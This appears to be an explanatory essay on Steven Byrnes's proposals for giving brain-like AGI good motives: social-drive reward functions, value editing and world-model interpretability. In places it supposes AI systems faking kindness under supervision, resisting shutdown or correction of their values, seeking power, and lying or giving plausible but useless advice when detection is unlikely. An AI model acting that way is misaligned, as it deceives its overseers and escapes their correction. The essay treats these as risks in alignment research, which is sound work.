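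One reader argued that people evolved to be mostly trustworthy because their ancestors did better when others trusted them, and trustworthiness was hard to fake. The reader suggested that developers could put AI under similar pressure without copying the brain's particular circuits, and that they could also watch everything the AI does and repeat any test. Byrnes replied that evolution selected the human reward function over many generations, whereas programmers normally write a reward function and leave it fixed while the agent learns. He also thinks that keeping up a pretence is easy, and compares it to talking about a television drama's plot and then about its actors. In his view, people find lying tiring mainly because most of them aren't sociopaths.

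Byrnes supports this with the idea of strategy-stealing. A ruthless agent can notice and copy anything a kind agent does that earns reward, so rewarding good results gives kindness no advantage. This shows that a clever ruthless agent could score as well as a kind one, but not that training would find the ruthless agent first, and Byrnes needs the other arguments for that. If he is wrong about how easily such an agent could keep pretending to be kind, close supervision might favour real kindness.

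### Motives that don't lead to power-seeking

An agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to gather money and computers, because these would help it achieve that goal. Byrnes thinks that most things an agent could come to value would lead to this problem, because the agent could always make more of them or make them more secure. For example, an agent that values solving climate change for its own sake, rather than because its programmer wants it solved, has a reason to resist if the programmer changes her mind.

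But many motives give an agent little reason to seek power. A woman who wants one cup of coffee this morning gains nothing by taking over the café, because she wants only a small amount, wants it soon, and can already get it in the ordinary way. Even an agent with a reason to seek power will do so only if it can get power at an acceptable risk and if seeking it doesn't conflict too strongly with something else the agent wants.

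Some motives concern how an agent acts rather than what happens later. *Foom and doom 2* (2025), another essay by Byrnes, distinguishes pure consequentialists, which care only about future outcomes, from impure ones, which also care about other things. For example, a plan to steal money for a good cause might score 1.0 for its outcome and −0.9 for being theft, while raising the money honestly scores 0.6 and 0. A pure consequentialist counts only the outcome scores and steals (1.0 against 0.6), while an impure one adds both scores for each plan and raises the money honestly (0.6 against 0.1).

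*Foom and doom 2* also describes an argument that impure consequentialists will become pure ones. As the agent reflects on its conflicting motives, those about outcomes may override the rest, since they give it reasons to plan ahead and remove obstacles. It might then try to weaken its desire to be honest, much as a person who wants to be healthy might try to weaken a craving for candy. However, if the agent values honesty, the thought of becoming less honest may itself have low valence. The result would depend on how strong each motive is and on when the agent becomes able to change itself, and no experiment on a system of this kind has measured either.

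## Proposals for giving such a system good motives

Byrnes has worked on two ways to give a brain-like AGI the motives its designers intend. One is to let the system learn about the world, after which the designers find the concept it should care about and set that concept's value directly. The other is to write a reward function modelled on the innate drives that make people care about each other. Both are hypotheses about machines that nobody has built. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, Byrnes wrote that both have "severe issues" that may have no solution, and that he had no better ideas.

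### Setting a value on a learned concept

Byrnes published the direct plan in 2023 and called it mediocre from the start. Programmers would edit an AGI to sharply raise the value it assigns to the concept "human flourishing." Byrnes compares this to what happens when someone hears a person she hugely admires say that the moon is awesome, and the value she assigns to "moon" jumps. She starts to enjoy looking at the moon, might collect moon-themed cards, and would be horrified by a plan to blow it up, although nobody has rewarded her for any of this.

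Developers would first let the system learn until it understood the concept of human flourishing, keeping it isolated in the meantime. It could do some of this learning passively, by predicting what comes next in videos. It has to understand the concept before it is able and willing to resist an edit to its motives.

Next, the programmers would look for latent variables that are active when someone in a video talks about human flourishing. These variables might stand for something other than human flourishing, such as "a person saying the words 'human flourishing'". The programmers would therefore also check when else the variables are active and what they connect to.

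The developers would then edit the value function. Suppose it is a weighted sum of latent variables, and they set the weight on human flourishing to 1 and every other weight to 0. A plan to clean up a town's water might activate the flourishing variable at 0.7 and so score 0.7, while a plan to cover the town in solar panels for no one's benefit would score 0.

Recharging the system's battery would score 0 too. A perfect planner would recharge anyway, because it would foresee that a flat battery would stop it from helping people. A real system might not think that far ahead, so Byrnes would let ordinary learning attach some value to useful steps, just as it attached value to the pavement outside the café. But nothing in the code would mark those steps as only a means to an end, and the system might come to want them for their own sake. Byrnes hopes each step would keep a lower value than the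 goal it serves.

Byrnes tentatively explains why liking a concept would make the system protect what the concept describes. He suggests that the thought of a disaster has two parts, with people flourishing in the first and gone in the second. The value falls from 1 to 0, and this drop counts against the thought, much as δ is negative when things get worse.

#### Why the plan is mediocre

Byrnes chose "human flourishing" partly because programmers could find that concept by showing the system videos. "I am being sincerely helpful" would be much harder to find, because they would have to catch the system being sincere, and sincere help looks the same from the outside as help with an ulterior motive.

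After the edit, the programmers would have no control over what the concept turned into. The concept of human flourishing combines things that usually go together, and new technology could separate them. For example, the system might have to decide whether people who had radically altered their bodies still counted as human, and Byrnes doesn't know what it would decide. He also points out that no person or animal has ever had motives like these, so there is little experience to show what else could go wrong.

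He is less worried that the system would trick itself into believing that everyone was flourishing, because it would judge the plan to deceive itself by its present values and find the plan bad. One reader replied that people fail at this all the time. Someone who says he values peace and harmony may really just avoid arguments and leave conflicts unresolved. If a friend points this out, he judges the harder goal she is offering by the easier one he already has. This is a good objection, because a system that protects its values from corruption would also resist having them corrected.

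In his review of 2025, Byrnes gives the clash with continual learning as a main concern about the direct plan. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he says he is now "much more pessimistic" about that plan than about the second route, and describes a dilemma that helps to explain why. If a teaching signal keeps correcting the system's values, the system will eventually reach situations in which the signal measures the wrong thing. If the corrections stop, as they do in the simplest form of the direct plan, the values stay attached to concepts whose meanings change. Byrnes leans towards continued correction, which he says also happens in people.

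### Reading the whole world model

The direct plan requires programmers to find one concept in the world model. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, alignment theorist Thane Ruthenis argues that if they could read and edit the entire world model, they could align an AGI even if its values and plans stayed opaque. People care about abstract things that no sensor measures, such as fairness, but with a readable world model, programmers could define a goal using the system's own concept of fairness. They could then retrain the system on that goal, or they could remove any bad motives the old policy had acquired by keeping only the world model and training a new policy on it.

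Ruthenis thinks the world model will be easier to read than the rest of the system. He relies partly on the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads different learners to divide it into similar concepts. He also argues that many parts of an agent have to use the world model, so its entries need a stable, shared format. Anyone who worked out that format could read all the entries. The inner workings of a value module need no such format, because other parts of the agent use only its output.

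Language models provide some evidence against this, as Ruthenis acknowledges. After researchers edited a model's stored facts to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it were there. But it didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome, which it should have done if it kept all its facts about Rome in one place. Ruthenis suspects that current networks aren't capable enough to need a unified world model, or that researchers have failed to spot the one they have. Either could be true, but for now his claim depends mostly on theory.

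In *Research Agenda* (2025), Ruthenis proposes using compression to build a readable world model with no agent attached. Suppose describing a café takes 200 bits, 150 of which are the same for every café. Describing 1,000 cafés separately takes 200,000 bits. Storing the shared part once, as the concept "café", takes about 150 + 1,000 × 50 = 50,150 bits. A program that looks for the shortest description of a huge amount of data should therefore discover useful concepts. If the program measures length in a language people can read, such as Python, it should also avoid describing the world with a neural network, because the description would have to list every parameter.

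Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. He considers the theory of learning a concept from suitable examples well developed. He has only an informal idea of how a program could recognise a familiar concept in unfamiliar data, and has barely started working out how it could sort raw data into suitable examples. His optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years, but one reader thought it would need a revolution in program induction, the automatic writing of programs that explain data. Even if the project succeeded, it would produce a world model without an agent, and such a model has no motives. Ruthenis hopes people could use its knowledge to solve alignment or find another way out of the danger.

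#### Four objections

In *A new version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” is out!*, Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability to make a brain-like AGI safe. Some of what it knows may be impossible to put into words, like the thousands of unspoken tricks that a charismatic salesperson uses. Its world model would also have millions of entries. At ten minutes per entry, a researcher would need more than 80 years of full-time work to get through a million of them. The system would also keep learning, so researchers would have to keep pausing it to check what had changed. A less careful company could overtake them by letting its own AGI run without these pauses.

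The shared format that Ruthenis expects would help most with the number of entries, because software could translate them in bulk. A standalone world model also wouldn't change while people were reading it, but it wouldn't learn anything new, which makes the competitor a bigger problem. Ruthenis could reply, perhaps rightly, that the salesperson's tricks belong to her habits and not to her world model, but in Byrnes's account a habit is a thought in the same world model as everything else.

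Byrnes supports interpretability as one part of a plan. Both of his routes may need it, because he would also consider using it to find concepts of human emotion for an artificial social drive.

### Building social drives into the reward function

The second route starts from the fact that some people turn out wise and kind. Byrnes attributes much of this to two innate rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that she is suffering. Approval Reward works the same way for a friend's feelings about oneself. It makes people want their friends to like and admire them, and Byrnes thinks it eventually produces pride in being a certain kind of person.

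He believes that a similar mechanism, probably run by different cells in the hypothalamus, produces two nastier rewards when the other person is an enemy:

| The other person is | She has feelings about anything | She has feelings about me |
|---|---|---|
| A friend | Sympathy: I want her to be happy | Approval: I want her to like me |
| An enemy | Schadenfreude: I want her to suffer | Provocation: I want to pick a fight |

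A very simple version of the rule would be:

reward = f × e

The reward is f × e, where e is how good the other person seems to feel, from −1 to 1, and f is 1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy. If a colleague is delighted by her promotion, so that e is 0.6, the reward is 0.6 for someone who sees her as a friend and −0.6 for someone who sees her as an enemy. In an AGI, programmers could fix f at 1, so that nobody's suffering would be rewarding. Byrnes thinks this may be a good idea, and that an AGI could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. However, his mechanism requires the system to briefly simulate what another person feels, and a system that had never felt spite might be bad at simulating it.

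#### How an innate circuit could detect a thought about a friend

Genes can't specify which neurons in the cortex will represent a particular friend or the idea that she is happy. This is the interface problem behind the scorecard, and Byrnes writes in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* that the social version had stumped him since he took up neuroscience in 2019. The paper's 2026 edition offers a hypothesis about the brain, which he calls a sketch.

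He starts with crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to cues such as faces, ways of walking, speech sounds and soft touch. The visual ones are in the superior colliculus, the part of the brainstem that also detects looming shapes. The amygdala then learns which activity in the cortex accompanies the innate signals. It could do this the way Byrnes's short-term predictors do. If a face detector fires whenever the friend walks in, a predictor can learn to respond to the cortex's representation of her, and later to the mere thought of her.

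Such a predictor might soon unlearn this, because when someone thinks about a friend while alone, the predictor's context includes the friend but the face detector does not fire, which suggests that the forecast was wrong. Byrnes also includes brainstem signals that direct attention and change the rate of learning. These could solve the problem by making the predictor learn mostly when a real person has caught someone's attention.

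The innate circuit also needs information about how the friend feels. Byrnes proposes that people learn concepts of emotion partly from their own bodies. A woman's innate circuits detect when she herself is delighted, so her brain can learn which activity in the cortex goes with delight. If she uses the same concept to understand her friend, the thought "she is delighted" produces a faint, brief echo of delight. The circuit now receives two signals, one for "I am thinking about a person" and one for the echo. Together they could trigger Sympathy Reward, even though the circuit has no information about who the friend is or why she is happy.

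#### Why the reward depends on thoughts

Suppose the woman is alone at home and realises that her friend's exam results must have come out well. She feels glad, although nothing has changed that an outside observer could see, because her reward depends on what she believes about her friend. A reward for making the friend smile would depend only on behaviour and its visible results, and Byrnes expects such rewards to encourage faking.

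*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* corrects its author's earlier view of why people aren't ruthless. He had associated kindness with pausing some of the brain's corrections, so that old values survive new experience. He now thinks that such pauses lead to things like phobias and fear of risk, and that kindness requires a reward that depends on the right thing, such as the belief that someone is happy.

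Rewards based on beliefs have their own weakness, because not knowing something can be more pleasant than knowing it. People sometimes avoid thinking about someone's suffering or stop seeing the sufferer as a person, and Byrnes believes innate drives influence this too. If a machine learned to do the same, it could avoid the negative reward without helping anyone.

#### What a machine would need

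To copy these drives, programmers would need to label the system's concepts of human emotion so that the reward function could use them. They could give the system emotions of its own and copy the brain's method, or they could let it watch people and then search its world model themselves for the right concepts. Byrnes leans towards the second approach, but the labels could go out of date as the system learned.

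The system would also have to think about people often enough for the drives to matter. Byrnes would make paying attention to people mildly rewarding, and would use ordinary face and speech detectors as the innate triggers. Watching videos could give the system sympathy for people, but it would need to talk with real people to want their approval, because the people in videos aren't thinking about it. The programmers could use face recognition software to choose whose approval the system cares about.

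### Evidence from mice

Byrnes points out in an update to his series that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting and sociability. The best of these animal findings come from experiments that switch the cells on or off.

In 2011, Dayu Lin, David Anderson and colleagues made cells in the lower part of the hypothalamus of male mice sensitive to light. When they turned on the light, the mice attacked females, which they would normally court, and even an inflated glove. Silencing cells in this area reduced fighting between males. In 2014, Zheng Wu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues activated a particular group of cells at the front of the hypothalamus in male mice that had never mated. Such males usually attack pups, but these became less aggressive and groomed the pups instead. Destroying the same cells made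 both males and females much worse parents.

Some neurons seem to be dedicated to the need for company. In 2025, Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues described one group that is active while a mouse is isolated and another that is active when it rejoins other mice. The mice needed touch to satisfy this drive. Strains of mice also differed in how strongly they reacted to isolation, as expected if genes affect the drive's strength.

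These experiments are good evidence that innate circuits can organise complex social behaviour. They suggest that the code for a social drive might be fairly short, which is mildly encouraging for engineers. But the attack on the glove shows that such a circuit can drive behaviour with little information about the target. None of these experiments tested whether the cells respond to a thought about an absent mouse, which is the part of Byrnes's theory that matters most for building a machine. A mouse that grooms pups may also have nothing like a person's concern for someone else's wishes.

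### Evidence from people

Byrnes thinks that a large part of the difference between adults' motives comes from genes, which set the strength of their innate drives. Twin studies are the usual way to test such claims. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar homes, a simple estimate is:

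share of variation due to genes = 2 × (correlation for identical twins − correlation for fraternal twins)

If the correlation for a trait such as kindness were 0.45 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, genes would account for 0.40 of the variation, the shared home for 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05, and everything else for the remaining 0.55. Real studies of adult personality also tend to find a substantial effect of genes and a small effect of the shared home. Twin studies of callousness in children find a substantial genetic effect too.

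Twin studies support Byrnes's claim that innate differences matter, but the genes could act through how the cortex learns instead of through social drives. The studies also measure only what makes people differ. If everyone in a country learned honesty from the same culture, that culture would be essential to honesty but would explain none of the variation in it. A machine with no human culture would be far outside the range of environments these studies cover.

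Psychopathy is a closer example of what happens when a social drive is weak. If a person can know what "cruel" means without being restrained by it, a machine could presumably learn all about suffering without caring about it. Engineers can't conclude from this that adding Sympathy Reward would be enough, because nobody has cured psychopathy that way.

Extreme upbringings show that innate drives aren't enough either. Some children who spent their early years in Romania's severely neglectful orphanages still had social difficulties long after loving families adopted them. They were presumably born with ordinary social drives, but these didn't develop normally without ordinary care. Engineers would therefore have to work out both an artificial social drive and the kind of early experience it needs.

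### Would human-like drives be good enough?

People with broadly similar innate drives have become both nurses and torturers. Byrnes would copy only some of these drives, leaving out spite, the pursuit of status and teenage angst, but those he would keep can also go wrong.

Sympathy Reward alone would make a powerful system want people to feel as much pleasure as possible. Byrnes imagines such a system strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. He relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, because in people it leads to respect for others' wishes and pride in following norms. He argues that Sympathy Reward will overwhelm everything else if it is extremely strong and do nothing if it is extremely weak, so some setting in between should work. That doesn't quite follow, because the system's behaviour could switch from indifference to forced bliss at a single point, with no safe range.

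Sympathy also needs the right targets. Some people care about the feelings of flies, and others don't. A machine whose sympathy was too narrow might treat people the way people treat bacteria, while one whose sympathy was too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to respond to people but not animals, and rely on people's concern for animals to protect the animals. That seems a weak safeguard for animals that few people care about.

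#### What happens when nobody can punish it

Byrnes's biggest concern at the end of 2025 was that social drives might only work among people of roughly equal power. He noticed that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed. Suppose lying has a benefit of 0.3 and being caught has a penalty of 10. With a 5% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is 0.5, so he would tell the truth. A superintelligence might reduce the chance to 0.1%. The expected penalty would then be 0.01, so it would lie.

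After arguing both sides in an imaginary dialogue, he concluded that fear of being caught isn't his main reason for being honest. He worries about being honest even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, but will happily annoy someone by disagreeing in public if he is sure he is right. He thinks the real reason is pride in being honest. If lying also subtracts 0.6 for lost pride, whether or not anyone finds out, honesty scores higher however small the chance of being caught. People can also care how they would look to a cartoon character or to Jesus, and they can't gain a cartoon character's approval by manipulating it.

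Byrnes thinks that motives like this could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only in a system set up the right way. His evidence is mostly introspection, and he has always lived among equals. He mentions Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, as someone who stayed "pretty sane and humble" with a great deal of power. But other rulers did not, and even Lee was far less powerful than a superintelligence would be.

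#### Does a good childhood last?

Programmers could raise an AGI among kind people, but it would keep learning after they released it. Byrnes compares this to children who follow their parents' rules at home, then move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. As a starting point, he suggests mostly ignoring the system's childhood and assuming that its long-run behaviour depends on its reward function and the real world.

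Evidence from the Romanian orphans suggests that this claim is too strong, at least for very bad childhoods, and Byrnes does say that the early environment matters. A system might also protect the values it learned early, as people do when they avoid heroin. But if he is even roughly right, good training data would not make up for a bad reward function.

#### Could culture do more of the work?

If Millidge is right that people learn many of their values through language, an AGI could learn some of them without an innate drive for each. Even in Byrnes's account, innate drives leave many of a person's values undetermined. He notes that someone who has always thought of bees as little machines may start to care about them after reading a blog post, or because her friends do. On his theory, Approval Reward makes her friends' opinion matter to her, but it doesn't specify that the opinion should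 be about bees.

Culture and innate drives could therefore both be necessary, but their effects are hard to separate in people because everyone has both. Engineers might be able to separate them by training several agents on the same human culture with different social rewards, and others with the same reward in different cultures. The results would apply to those agents, and might change as the agents became more capable.

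### Teaching a system to be proud of honesty

If pride makes honesty last, the designers need some influence over what the system takes pride in. Byrnes describes two ways people come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. Bob may admire people who know about wine and want them to admire him. Or he may love drinking wine, then come to admire other people who love it and feel proud to be someone they would approve of.

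Byrnes doubts that an AGI would learn to be honest from wanting a particular person's approval, because it would get that approval whenever it seemed honest. He also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn, because the world model is already learning to predict what the person does next, which is affected by how the system appears to them.

Byrnes prefers the second way. The programmers would make confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful, and hope that this grows into pride in finding the truth and explaining it to others. He thinks this is how he became so scrupulous himself. He imagines the result as a "disagreeable nerd" that can read everything people have written, tells them what it thinks about the dangers of AI, and leaves the decisions to them.

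The weak point is the step from loving truth to sharing it honestly, since a swindler also hates being confused. Byrnes thinks that some kind of crosstalk between a person's thoughts about herself and her thoughts about others links the two, but he is unsure how it works. Although this is his favourite plan, he expects it to fail, and he admits that nobody who knew only about algorithms would propose such a convoluted scheme.

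#### Caution instead of kindness

A reader of the same essay suggested making AGIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small, certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. Suppose an agent values an amount x at 1 − e^(−x). A guaranteed payment of 2 is worth about 0.86, while a rebellion with a 50% chance of winning the whole world and a 50% chance of leaving the agent with nothing is worth only 0.5. The agent therefore takes the payment, whatever it wants to spend it on.

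Byrnes replied that the most important jobs don't come with a guaranteed payment. Suppose a company asks the agent how to stop someone else's dangerous superintelligence. If its honest advice fails, or people ignore it, the agent gets nothing. In the example, giving honest advice is better for the agent than rebelling only if the advice has at least a 58% chance of success. The agent could also give advice that merely sounds good, collect its payment and let the disaster happen later.

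The reader answered that a risk-averse agent would settle for making a disaster less likely, and that companies could also pay the agent later. They didn't reach agreement. Risk aversion looks useful for tasks that people can check, but Byrnes's example shows that it doesn't by itself make an agent honest about tasks they can't check.

### Reward function design as a field

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes asks other researchers to study which reward functions, if any, would produce agents that aren't ruthless. Reinforcement learning researchers have put far more effort into getting agents to maximise a reward than into deciding what the reward should be. Among the projects he recommends, he rates this one four stars out of five, or five when the work is aimed directly at alignment.

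A few ideas already exist. Curiosity rewards encourage an agent to explore things it can't yet predict, and inverse reinforcement learning could supply a reward inferred from people's behaviour. Reward shaping adds hints that help an agent learn faster, and in its standard form the new reward is:

r + γ·Φ(next) − Φ(now)

Φ is a score that the programmer gives each situation. If γ is 1 and the programmer scores the desk at 0 and the pavement outside the café at 0.5, the agent gets an extra 0.5 for walking from the desk to the pavement and loses it if it walks back. These extra rewards cancel out over any round trip, so they don't change which plan is best. This makes them safe to add, but they can't make a selfish agent kind, because a social drive would have to change what the agent wants.

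The companion essay *Reward Function Design* presents human social instincts as apparent proof that suitable reward functions exist, and raises the question of what general principle makes them work. Engineers who knew that principle might find a simpler reward function than the human one.

Byrnes's 2026 results are conceptual. They include the distinction between the two sources of pride, the correction about what makes people kind, and a longer list of ways the plan could fail. He hasn't yet produced a complete reward function with tests for each of its assumptions. His next project is to compare his theory with research on personality, to learn which differences in innate drives lead some people to care about the truth and others to tell people what they want to hear.
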